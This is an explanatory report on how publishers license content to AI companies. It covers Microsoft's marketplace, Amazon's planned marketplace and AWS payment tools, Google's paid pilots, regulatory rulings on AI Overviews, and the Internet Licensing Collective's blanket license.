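Microsoft has publicly argued that licensed content is worth paying for mainly by citing three improvements that Kolar described to Digiday: more successful sessions, more clicks and more citations. It hasn't given figures or said what counts as a successful session.

All three measures could improve without the answers becoming more accurate. If Copilot receives ten licensed articles besides the web pages it already found, it may cite more sources while giving the same answer. People may click on a source because the answer interested them or because it left out what they needed. A successful session sounds closer to what a buyer wants, but it could mean only that the user didn't ask the question again, and people who believe a wrong answer don't ask again either.

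Accuracy matters a great deal for the uses Microsoft gives as examples, such as asking whether two medications interact or whether a financial policy applies to one's situation. A confident wrong answer to either question could do real harm, and more citations might make people trust the wrong answer more.

A more convincing test would be to ask Copilot the same questions twice, once with licensed articles and once with only the open web. People would grade the answers without knowing which were which. The open web is the right comparison because an AI builder that refuses to buy the Gazette's investigation can still use a free article that summarizes it.

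Others in the business agree with Microsoft that better sources help. James Smith has seen similar improvements among his clients, according to Digiday. He co-founded Human Native, a British startup that turns publishers' content into data for AI companies and that Cloudflare has since bought. Roberts argues that clean, well-structured content also makes AI products cheaper to run. Both may well be right, but they sell content or help others sell it, and neither offered figures that a buyer could use to set a budget.

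### Why Microsoft wants a marketplace

One common explanation is that Microsoft lost the search market to Google and doesn't want to repeat that with AI. The analyst Brian Wieser told Digiday that advertising pays for traditional search, which makes strong ties with media companies essential. On this view, Microsoft could accept modest income from the marketplace if it helped Copilot compete.

Roberts pointed to a more direct source of income. When an AI product uses a publisher's article, the publisher gets paid, and Microsoft can charge for the computing on Azure. "That makes it not a cost for Microsoft," he told the Las Vegas conference. His argument makes sense if the buyer is another company that runs its product on Azure. It is weaker for Copilot, because Microsoft has to pay for both the article and the computing, and it doesn't apply to the buyers Kolar hopes to attract from outside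 Azure.

Microsoft's interests as an AI company can also conflict with its interests as a marketplace owner. At the same conference, Kolar advised publishers and retailers to let AI crawlers into their sites. He said that four out of five websites block them, and that a business that AI products can't read is effectively closed. AdExchanger noted that this advice serves Microsoft, whose own AI products need publishers' data. But if every publisher followed the advice, AI builders could get much of the same content without paying, and the marketplace would have less to sell.

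People Inc. does the opposite, admitting 38 crawlers and blocking 30,000 to 35,000 others each day, according to Roberts. He said he and Kolar didn't really disagree, because he thought the advice was mainly for shops that want chatbots to recommend their products. The distinction seems sensible, since a shop gets paid when a customer buys something, while a newspaper may get nothing when a chatbot repeats its reporting. Roberts also acknowledged that most sites are too small to gain bargaining power by blocking crawlers.

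### The gatekeeper objection

David Buttle, founder of the consultancy DJB Strategies, told Digiday that if the marketplace succeeded and Microsoft came to control publishers' access to AI companies, the temptation and shareholder pressure to use that power against publishers would be "immense". He compared this with Google, which in his view weakened publishers gradually over decades and could introduce AI Overviews because publishers had nowhere else to go. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* similarly argues that generative AI is repeating many of the patterns of search and social media, but faster and on a larger scale.

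The danger would probably develop slowly. Suppose the Gazette earned $50,000 a year from the marketplace and used it to pay a reporter. Microsoft could then raise its technology fee, change the standard contract or show the newspaper less data about how AI builders use its work. The Gazette might dislike each change but find none bad enough to justify leaving the marketplace and losing the reporter. Microsoft would have even more influence over a publisher's income if it also supplied the software that selects articles, as it may for Scout.

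According to Microsoft's announcement, participation is voluntary, and publishers set their own terms and keep ownership of their content. This protects a publisher that is deciding whether to join, but protects it less once it depends on the money. Appearing in Google Search was always voluntary too, and hardly any sites left AI Overviews once Google let them.

Competition is a stronger answer, and Buttle prefers it. He wants several marketplaces, so that publishers can take their work elsewhere. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of *Time*, welcomed Amazon's plans for much the same reason. Publishers can still sell directly, as People Inc. does to OpenAI and Meta.

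But having several marketplaces won't help the Gazette much if each has captive customers. Roberts called the cloud platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google the obvious places to build marketplaces, because companies run their AI products there. If AI builders bought content only from their own cloud provider, the Gazette would have to join all three marketplaces to reach every buyer, and it would lose all of a provider's customers if it left that provider's marketplace. Competition would protect the Gazette better if AI builders could easily switch marketplaces without moving their products to another cloud. Microsoft's plan to serve builders that don't use Azure would help, especially if its rivals did the same.

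In December 2026, Microsoft was far from being a gatekeeper, and the more immediate problem for publishers in its marketplace was a shortage of buyers. The shortage also gives publishers some bargaining power for now, because Microsoft needs well-known names to attract AI builders. This is a good time for publishers to ask for outside audits, limits on fees and the right to leave with their data.

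## Amazon's planned marketplace

As of December 5, 2026, Amazon doesn't seem to have announced or launched a marketplace for publishers' content, nearly ten months after news of the plan came out. Publishers that fear Microsoft could become a gatekeeper want it to have competitors, and in February 2026 Amazon looked likely to become one. Amazon has released several tools that are easy to confuse with a marketplace, and it still licenses articles directly for its own products.

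### The report and Amazon's reply

The Information reported on February 9 that Amazon was planning a marketplace where AI companies could buy publishers' content, citing two people who had spoken with Amazon about the plan.

The report also described slides that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, had sent out before a conference for publishers the next day. According to Reuters' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (2026), the slides mentioned a content marketplace among the products that publishers could use in their businesses. AWS grouped it with Bedrock, its service for building AI products on models from several developers, and Quick Suite, a set of AI tools for office work.

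This is decent evidence that Amazon had a plan, but weak evidence of how far the plan had progressed. The two people knew what Amazon had told them, which may not have included whether anyone had started building the marketplace. A company can also put a product on a slide to find out whether customers want it.

Other outlets differed from The Information in how certain they made the plan sound. Publishers Weekly said Amazon was going to announce the marketplace that same week, while PetaPixel's *Amazon May Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Firms* said Amazon was considering one.

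Amazon neither confirmed nor denied any of this. A spokesperson said the company had long-standing relationships with publishers across AWS, retail, advertising, Alexa and AGI (its group that develops AI models), but had "nothing specific to share on this subject at this time". Amazon announced nothing about the marketplace at the conference on February 10, though one attendee told Digiday they had expected to hear more about it.

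The reports leave out most of what a publisher would need to know. They don't give prices or fees, or make clear whether AI builders would license articles for grounding, training or both. They also don't say whether Amazon would buy content there for its own products, as Microsoft does for Copilot in its marketplace.

### What AWS released in the meantime

The obvious occasion for a launch was re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, which ran in Las Vegas from November 30 to December 3, 2026. AWS announced changes to AWS Marketplace there, but this is an existing online store where AWS customers buy other companies' software and services.

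The main change is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, can now do some of the shopping. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a company's website and needs a sign-in service for the login page. The company can give the agent a budget and rules for which purchases a person must approve. The agent can then choose a service, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month of use.

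AWS is adding a category for data, which is closer to publishing than the rest of the update. An agent assessing a startup could, for example, fetch funding figures from the business database Crunchbase. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that developers can set up their agents to buy "software, APIs, data and content" from sellers that accept the x402 payment protocol. The charge goes on the customer's existing AWS bill. Sellers have to register, pass the same review as other AWS Marketplace sellers and connect their product to AWS's payment software.

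The new tools look more like a payment system that a content marketplace could use than like the marketplace in the slides. Neither account mentions a news publisher, a standard license for articles, or reports on how AI products use them. The word "content" does suggest that the Harbor Gazette might be able to sell articles through the tools.

AWS had been building up to the marketplace for months. In May it previewed payment features for agents built on Bedrock, which could let a financial agent buy stock exchange data, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds agentic payment features to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). In June it released a tool, made partly for publishers, that charges AI crawlers for each page they request. A site can set one price for verified search crawlers and another for crawlers that collect training data (AWS, 2026).

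The June tool deals with the problem Microsoft complains about, since a publisher can use it without negotiating a contract with each AI company. AWS charges no fee on the publisher's earnings from its content, but the publisher has to deliver its site through CloudFront, AWS's network for serving web pages.

A charge on crawlers still differs from a marketplace for grounding, because the builder pays for each fetch rather than each use in an answer. Suppose the Gazette charges 1 cent per page, and an AI builder fetches the bridge investigation once, stores it and uses it in 5,000 answers. The Gazette earns 1 cent, but it would earn $50 if the builder paid $10 per 1,000 uses. The Gazette could forbid stored copies in the license terms that AWS sends to the crawler with the price, but it would have trouble finding out whether the builder had kept one.

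Amazon may have decided that these tools make a separate content marketplace unnecessary, dropped the plan for other reasons, or kept working on it. It hasn't said which, and the tools are consistent with all three.

### What a cloud company could bring

The biggest problem in Microsoft's marketplace is a shortage of buyers, while AWS already has many companies that buy through it. Customers have more than 3 million subscriptions on AWS Marketplace, and over 99 percent of the 1,000 largest AWS customers have at least one, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode*. Nearly all of the largest customers have therefore already set up a way to pay, though these figures are about software and don't show how many customers want newspaper articles.

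An insurance company might use Bedrock to build an assistant for its claims staff. Local reporting on floods, fires and closed bridges might help the assistant answer their questions. Today the insurer would have to find the Gazette, negotiate a license, get its purchasing department to approve the newspaper as a supplier and arrange payment, then do the same for every other town where it has customers. Few insurers would bother. If AWS had already approved 500 local newspapers and could add the charges to the insurer's monthly bill, the developer might be able to license them all in an afternoon.

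AWS also has an advantage in how it counts customers' spending commitments. Large cloud customers often promise to spend a minimum amount over a period in return for a discount, and AWS counts some purchases from other companies toward that promise. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for large organizations, through AWS Marketplace in November 2026, and customers can apply eligible spending on it to their AWS commitments, according to a notice in Newsroom America.

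If AWS treated article licenses the same way, some could cost the buyer almost nothing extra. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $5 million this year but expects to use only $4.8 million of computing. It would have to pay the remaining $200,000 anyway, so it could spend $50,000 of that on local news without increasing its total bill. A customer that already spends more than it promised would gain nothing. AWS hasn't said that it would count content licenses toward the promised amount.

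AWS might also be able to charge publishers very little. *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In 'Game-Changer' Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AWS cut the fee that consultants and similar partners pay to sell their services through AWS Marketplace from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Jay Modh, the chief executive of one of these partners, Intuitive.AI, expects AWS to earn far more as a result, because customers who buy such services also use more AWS computing. The lower fee doesn't cover articles, but the same reasoning would apply to them. Jon Roberts of People Inc. made much the same argument about Microsoft and Azure.

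Amazon's marketplace would do little about the search traffic publishers have lost. Scott Messer, founder of the consultancy Messer Media, told Digiday that Amazon's entry was "not significant" for publishers' fears about AI Overviews and ChatGPT, although it would bring "a heavyweight into the ring". Amazon develops its own models, including a family called Nova, but has no chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT or Gemini.

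### Amazon's direct deals with publishers

Amazon's best-documented agreement is with *The New York Times*, which announced it on May 29, 2025. It was the newspaper's first license for generative AI, and it came while the *Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The deal runs for several years and covers news articles, recipes from NYT Cooking and content from the sports site The Athletic.

Under its licensing deal with The New York Times, Amazon can display summaries and short excerpts in real time in products such as the voice assistant Alexa, and can train its own foundation models on the material, according to Reuters' *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal* (2025). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products.

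The agreement leaves out Wirecutter, the *Times*'s product recommendation site. Asked why, a spokesperson said only that "Amazon and Wirecutter have a longstanding relationship," according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*. Wirecutter earns commissions when readers buy something through its links. If Alexa told people which vacuum cleaner Wirecutter recommends, they might never use the link. That may be why the *Times* handled the site separately, but neither company has given a reason.

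Amazon pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year in cash, people familiar with the deal told *The Wall Street Journal*. To Vima also ran the report, as *Amazon to pay New York Times at least $20 million a year*. The annual payment is equal to nearly 1 percent of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue and about half of what News Corp gets from OpenAI each year.

To earn $20 million a year from a marketplace at a CPM of $10, the *Times* would need Amazon's products to use its articles 2 billion times a year, or about 5.5 million times a day. The comparison with its Amazon deal isn't exact, because part of that payment is for training and nobody has disclosed how much. But it suggests why a publisher that can get a deal like this wouldn't give it up for a marketplace with few buyers.

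The *Times* may also have seen Amazon as less of a threat than OpenAI or Google. An anonymous executive at another large publisher made this argument in Digiday's *Amazon and The New York Times' AI deal signals a new wave*. Amazon mainly uses its models for Alexa and its shopping assistant, Rufus, whereas ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode are more likely to draw readers away from the newspaper's site. If that is right, publishers might accept less money from Amazon than from a company that competes with them for readers.

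Before its deal with the *Times*, Amazon already had content licenses with more than 200 publishers for Alexa+, the version of its assistant built on a large language model, announced in February 2025. These publishers include Forbes, Reuters, *Time* and *The Washington Post*, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast and Hearst strike Amazon AI licensing deals for Rufus*. The licenses are hard to reconcile with the *Journal*'s description of the *Times* deal as Amazon's first of its kind with a publisher. The deal may have been the first to include training, or just the first that a publisher announced by itself.

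About six weeks later, Condé Nast and Hearst confirmed multi-year licenses for Rufus. Hearst's covers its newspapers and its magazines, which include *Good Housekeeping* and *Cosmopolitan*. The companies didn't disclose the terms. Lifestyle magazines have for years answered questions that a shopper might ask Rufus, such as which moisturizer is best for dry skin or what to wear to a summer wedding. Amazon can earn money when the shopper buys the moisturizer, so it has a clearer way to pay for an article than the maker of a free chatbot does.

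Five of the seven publishers that Microsoft named in February also license content to Amazon: Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst, USA Today Co. and Vox Media. Amazon would therefore already have contacts at these publishers if it opened a marketplace. It would probably still need new contracts to sell their articles to other companies, because the licenses that publishers have described are for uses in Amazon's own products, such as quoting *Vogue* in Rufus.

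These deals could make a marketplace harder to start. Amazon already has licenses from hundreds of publishers for its assistants, so it has less need to buy articles there than Microsoft did for Copilot. Unless Amazon moved those deals into the marketplace, nearly all the demand would have to come from other companies.

Amazon also pays for text that it could get for free. It is a partner of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, although neither had announced this before 2026, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's articles under an open license, so partners pay mainly for fast and reliable delivery. This is encouraging for marketplaces because it means large AI companies will pay for convenience even when they don't need to buy permission.

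Amazon reportedly buys printed books and destroys them while turning them into training data, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI*. This is cheaper than licensing them, since a copy costs a few dollars, but it comes with no license to train a model on the book. Amazon seems willing to pay publishers for licenses when it needs fresh articles or wants to display their work, but less willing when it can buy one copy and train on that.

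### Could AWS ban unlicensed content?

Messer suggested to Digiday that Amazon could use its AWS contracts to give publishers protection that a marketplace alone can't. The contracts already exclude services that infringe copyright, such as The Pirate Bay. Messer imagined AWS adding a rule against "using stolen content on our servers" and closing the accounts of AI companies that broke it.

The threat would be serious. An AI builder that loses its cloud account may lose its whole product that day, whereas a copyright suit can take years and may end in a payment the company can afford. The builder could move to another provider, but moving a large system takes time and money, and licensing a few newspapers would probably be cheaper. Amazon hasn't said it is considering such a rule.

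AWS would first have to decide what counts as stolen. This is easy for a site that offers complete copies of new films, but much harder for a chatbot that paraphrases the Gazette's investigation into why the bridge closed. The facts are free to use, and the copying behind the answer may be fair use. Banning only infringement would require AWS to make legal judgments about its own customers, while banning all unlicensed copying would forbid some things that the law allows, possibly including ordinary search engines.

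AWS would also have to find out how its customers use the articles. An article can be one of millions of documents in a private database, and after a model is trained on it, there is no article left to look for. AWS could act on complaints from publishers, but the Gazette usually can't see inside a customer's system either. Inspecting customers' data would also conflict with the control over that data that AWS sells them. On December 2, 2026, AWS announced that organizations could run the Claude models of the AI developer Anthropic inside their own data centers and keep sensitive work under their own control, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

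The commercial problem is probably worse. Suppose an AI builder spends $10 million a year on AWS computing, and a strict rule would force it to license $200,000 of articles. If AWS charged a marketplace fee of 2.5 percent, it would earn $5,000 from those licenses. To earn that fee, AWS would risk losing a $10 million customer, unless Microsoft and Google adopted the same rule and the builder had nowhere else to go.

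Some of the companies that publishers most want to stop are also Amazon's partners. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by mid-2025, according to Digiday. OpenAI, which the *Times* is suing, sells through AWS Marketplace, and in October 2026 AWS listed a Bedrock agent service powered by OpenAI's technology. A strict rule might also cover Amazon's own models if Amazon trains them on books it has bought but not licensed.

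A narrower rule would be more realistic. AWS could require sellers in a content marketplace to prove that they own what they offer, which would keep out a company reselling scraped copies of the Gazette. It could also close a customer's account after a court rules against that customer. Either measure would help against small operators that copy whole articles, but publishers would still have to negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic or sue them.

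## Google's pilot that pays for contributions to AI answers

Google pays publishers through its "AI contribution pilot" rather than a marketplace. Google is the only buyer, and it alone decides whether to pay for an article and how much. Microsoft, by contrast, lets publishers set minimum prices and hopes that many AI builders will buy from them.

### How the pilot works

In April 2026, links to the pilot appeared in Google's support pages (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report*, 2026). Little more was known until September 14, when *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described screenshots and a help document that participants see.

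Publishers join through Search Console, the free dashboard where site owners check how their pages perform in Google Search. After accepting the program's terms and entering their payment details, they get an extra panel with their earnings for the month. The panel shows some history, but not how Google calculated the figure. The pilot covers the Gemini app, AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search.

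Google pays for content only if it "contributes significantly" to the creation of an answer, according to the help document quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). Publishers earn nothing when Google's system uses a page after the stage at which web pages can shape the answer, either to confirm a fact or to add a link.

Suppose someone asks when the closed bridge will reopen. If Google's model bases its answer on the Harbor Gazette's article, the Gazette may earn something. If the model writes the answer from the city's website and Google then adds a link to the Gazette, the newspaper earns nothing, so it can't estimate its earnings by counting how often Google cites it. The rule has one advantage for small publishers, which is that a famous brand shouldn't earn more just for appearing in a lot of links.

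Google hasn't explained publicly what "significantly" means, and measuring one source's contribution to an answer is difficult. If an answer draws a little from each of ten newspapers, Google might pay each a small amount or pay none of them.

Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September, according to Davies and Guaglione. Many were outside the news business, and the offer appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones. Two weeks later, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that Google was paying roughly 100 publishers.

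### What publishers earn

The payments vary widely. One publisher that joined early is earning more than $1 million a year, and another had received $50,000 to $60,000 after a few months. Some smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes these figures from a report by The Information.

According to the passage that headline is based on, several small and midsize sites got less than a tenth of a percent of their advertising revenue, while the money was a more noticeable part of income for the publisher earning over $1 million. The headline reads as if all 100 publishers get a tenth of a percent.

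For most small sites, though, the pilot doesn't make up for lost search traffic. Suppose the Gazette sells $2 million of advertising a year. A tenth of a percent of that is $2,000. If a quarter of its advertising depends on readers from Google Search, and 40 percent of those readers disappear, it loses $200,000.

Publishers tend to earn more from subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This makes sense if Google pays for influence on an answer, because a model that finds only one good article on a subject has to rely on it heavily. The Gazette's bridge investigation may also have little competition, but far fewer people ask about the bridge than about a popular game.

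### The hidden calculation and the "legal fig leaf"

One person told Digiday that the pilot was "quite black box". Some participants don't know how Google calculates their payments, which can rise or fall from month to month without explanation. If the Gazette's earnings dropped from $150 to $90, it couldn't tell whether people had asked fewer questions about the subjects it covers or Google had changed the formula.

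An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google seems to be testing a deal in which it uses publishers' content and decides what the content is worth. Other publishers hope to learn what makes content valuable to Google's AI and adapt their work accordingly. They won't learn much from a single monthly figure, however. The Gazette, for example, would need to know at least which articles had earned the money.

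Critics quoted by Digiday also called the pilot a "legal fig leaf". They presumably suspect that Google wants to be able to tell courts and regulators that it pays publishers, while paying most of them very little. This protection would be cheap, because even if all 100 publishers earned $1 million each a year, the pilot would cost $100 million a year, less than 0.03 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a €460 million fine was equal to 0.13 percent of that turnover, which implies a turnover of about €350 billion.

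But small payments are poor evidence of Google's motive, because a real experiment might also start small. The pilot could even weaken Google's legal position. Google would find it harder to argue that websites' contributions to its answers are worth nothing after paying some websites for them.

Google told Digiday that it is still learning from the pilot, an early test of ways to pay for good content, and that it also gives publishers traffic and tools. It pointed to a June 2026 post, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, in which Google vice president Markham Erickson wrote that the company was piloting a new way to work with websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more accurate through grounding. Erickson also wrote that Google was still sending websites "billions of clicks" every day. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many clicks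 publishers have lost.

The pilot is a change of policy for Google. In October 2024, when the company was putting advertisements in AI Overviews, a spokesperson said it would not share the revenue with the publishers it cited, Fortune (2024) reported. Google describes the pilot as an early test, which is a reasonable excuse for erratic payments but a weaker one for not showing participants which pages earned the money.

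### What a publisher can refuse

Unlike Microsoft, Google didn't have to persuade publishers to supply their articles, because nearly all of them already let its crawler in to get search traffic. A publisher can leave the pilot at any time, but Google would probably keep using its pages in AI answers without paying, since it used publishers' pages this way before it paid anyone for them.

The Gazette needs other controls to keep its articles out of the answers. Google-Extended, the robots.txt line that blocks Gemini training, also stops the Gemini app from grounding answers in the site's pages. It doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Until 2026, a publisher could stay out of those only by giving up search traffic.

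The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) changed this on June 3, 2026. The CMA says Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches in the UK, and had already given it "strategic market status". That status lets the CMA set rules for a powerful company without first showing that it broke the law. Google must now let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. When Google uses their work in an AI answer, it must credit them with clear links.

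Google also has to give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. This could be as useful to the Gazette as the right to refuse, because a publisher that knows how often people see its work in AI answers can better judge what Google pays for it. Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply in full.

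Google began testing its new setting in Search Console the same month. It mentioned its discussions with the CMA in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. By the end of August, the setting was available to all websites, not just British ones. Erickson wrote that Google doesn't use such choices as ranking signals in ordinary search. Later in June, the CMA added some protection by requiring Google to rank businesses fairly, including in AI Overviews, according to a second CMA announcement.

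The CMA expects that the right to refuse will help publishers negotiate. In principle it should, because the Gazette can now threaten to withhold its articles from AI answers without disappearing from search. But losing one regional newspaper would hardly affect Google, while the Gazette would lose its place in a product with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. The threat would be more convincing if it came from a publisher with information that nobody else has, or from many publishers leaving together, but so far hardly any have left.

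The CMA did not order Google to pay anyone, but it said it could bring forward work on measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" if they were needed.

### Complaints in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, is investigating whether Google pays publishers fairly for using their content in AI services and whether they can refuse such use without losing their place in search. Around September 1, it asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use Google's new setting and what commercial factors would affect their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

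Publishers' reasons for staying matter because the low number of departures can support either side. Google could argue that publishers stay because AI Overviews benefit them, while publishers could answer that they stay because competitors would take their place. The setting gives them a choice either way, but if they stay because of competitors, they have little power to ask for money.

Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 22, 2026. Within three weeks, the country's daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) reports that the newspapers want the authority to make Google pay for the overviews, and compares their request with a July ruling against Meta.

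In late October, five other French publisher groups took their evidence to the European Commission, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or roughly €35 billion. A fine near that size is unlikely, but even a much smaller one would cost Google far more than the pilot.

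Neither the Commission nor the French authority seems to have decided these complaints by early December 2026. The €460 million fine comes from a July decision in a different case, under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest online platforms. That decision doesn't cover AI Overviews.

### Penske Media's lawsuit

In the United States, publishers that made a similar argument in court have lost. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, and the education company Chegg each sued Google in 2025. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to make them provide content for AI products, which then took away their readers. Google replied that it has no duty to index publishers' work on the terms they prefer.

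Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, the companies had relied on an agreement in which publishers give Google content in return for search traffic. Mehta found that they had described only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement."

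This is a serious problem for publishers because the old exchange of content for readers was almost never written down. Even if publishers were right that it existed, in Mehta's view that wasn't enough for their antitrust claims.

*グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, a report by 久遠 (2026) on the Japanese media site Media Innovation, describes other weaknesses in the suits. The companies also made a tying claim, which alleges that a seller forces customers who want one product to accept another, but they failed to show that search and AI answers were separate products. Mehta also found their definition of the market too vague to support a claim of attempted monopoly. He ended the case without examining the state-law claims.

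Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that antitrust law couldn't replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause. Rao (2026) noted in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that this was the second such defeat of the year, after Mehta rejected similar claims from another publisher in March. Penske can appeal but doesn't seem to have announced that it will. The ruling doesn't settle whether Google infringes copyright when it uses publishers' articles.

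### Google's agreements with news publishers

Google pays some news organizations under separate contracts. It first sought about 20 national news organizations for a pilot, according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*. By June 2026, its News AI pilot included more than 200 publications worldwide, and Google expected to add more that year and the next. The British newspaper group Reach and the broadcaster CNN were the latest to sign AI deals with Google as of mid-October, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

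Erickson's post also mentions an older program, Extended News Previews, which pays for showing press content in search results. The post gives no prices for any of the three.

| Program | Who is paid | What Google pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI contribution pilot | About 100 publishers, many outside news | Significant contributions to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| News AI pilot | More than 200 publications worldwide | Enhanced content rights and special ways of delivering content |
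| Extended News Previews | More than 5,500 European publications | Display of press content in Search, including its AI features |

Google already pays thousands of European publications some money through Extended News Previews that covers the display of their work in AI answers. In the European dispute, these publications can still argue that Google pays too little, or that showing a few lines of an article is worth less than using it to write the answer.

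In one experiment in the News AI pilot, Google shows AI summaries of articles from participating publishers and pays them for taking part. The analyst Greg Sterling questioned whether the summaries would make readers less likely to click, according to PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns*. The payment may partly compensate publishers for that risk.

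Publishers in the News AI pilot have more to bargain with than those in the contribution pilot. They can offer Google rights and forms of delivery that it doesn't get from crawling their pages, and they can refuse to sign if the price is too low. In the contribution pilot, Google pays afterwards, at a price it chooses, for pages it has already crawled. This may be why large publishers have shown less interest in it. The Gazette might prefer a negotiated contract too, but it has less to offer than CNN, and Google has much less reason to negotiate with it.

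## A collective license with one fee for many publishers

A regional newspaper has almost no influence over what Google pays it, but several thousand publishers might get a better price by selling together. The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit that called itself the RSL Collective until November 2026, offers AI builders a blanket license to its members' content and divides the fee among them. Yahoo became its first customer on November 12 (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

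### What a site can state with RSL

The collective grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the standard website owners use to set terms for AI crawlers. Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther launched both in September 2025. Leeds is a former chief executive of the search site Ask.com, and Walther co-created RSS, the format websites use to send out new posts. A site can use the standard without joining the collective.

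With robots.txt alone, a site can only allow crawlers or ask them to stay out. RSL adds a line that points to machine-readable license terms. The site can offer its content for free or require attribution, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time an AI company uses the content to generate a response, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*.

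The sample code in RSL Collective's *Collective License* has one entry for the permitted use, such as training, and another for the payment. A site can also add limits by country or type of user. For example, the Harbor Gazette could let AI products in the United States use its bridge investigation in their answers in return for a royalty, but not allow training on it.

Crawlers can ignore RSL, just as they can ignore robots.txt. None of the new licensing standards had real enforcement in late 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*. Leeds left enforcement to courts, regulators and the companies that deliver websites' pages. Three of those companies, Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, have signed up to use RSL to check crawlers, according to Veseling's *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (2026). If they block crawlers that have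 no license, RSL's terms will have some force, at least on the sites they serve.

### Who belongs and how a publisher joins

The collective had just over 50 partners in late 2025 and about 1,500 members the following spring, when Leeds spoke to the Reuters Institute. They included the Associated Press, the *Guardian*, People Inc., *USA Today* and Reddit. At its November relaunch, the collective counted more than 3,000 "media brands, content owners and publishing platforms", according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). That figure includes brands, so a company that owns 200 newspapers might account for a good part of it.

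To join, the Gazette would post an RSL file on its site declaring that it was opting into the collective. Membership is free. The newspaper could keep some articles out, turn down a particular AI company's license, and go on selling the same work directly or through a marketplace. John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, told a webinar that a publisher can join one month and leave the next. The collective pays its running costs out of the license fees and caps them at 10 percent, according to 久遠 (2026), in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*.

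These easy terms probably explain much of the growth in membership, but they also make it weak evidence that publishers are committed. Eric Aledort, an executive at the publisher Arena Group, told Digiday that "it seemed crazy to say no". A publisher that joined because the terms were easy may still turn down the license with Yahoo, and it isn't clear how many members have accepted it.

### What Yahoo pays

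Yahoo pays a blanket fee so that Scout, its AI search engine, can use the collective's content. Leeds wouldn't tell Guaglione the amount, but said it depends on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Yahoo earns from Scout. A year earlier, the collective had hired an economist to work out its prices and expected to charge a percentage of revenue with some minimums. Whether Yahoo's contract includes a minimum isn't public.

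The percentage itself seems to rise as the buyer's revenue grows. "As the revenue scales, the percentage scales," Leeds said. To illustrate with invented rates, a startup earning $5 million might pay 2 percent, or $100,000, while a company earning $100 million might pay 5 percent, or $5 million. Leeds said this leaves room for new companies while making those that earn a lot from publishers' work help sustain it.

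Revenue sharing has a drawback for publishers, because a popular product can earn very little. An AI builder may give its chatbot away for two years to attract users and only then start selling advertisements. The Gazette would earn money from the start at a CPM of $10, but with a share of revenue it would earn almost nothing until the advertisements arrived, unless the contract had a minimum fee.

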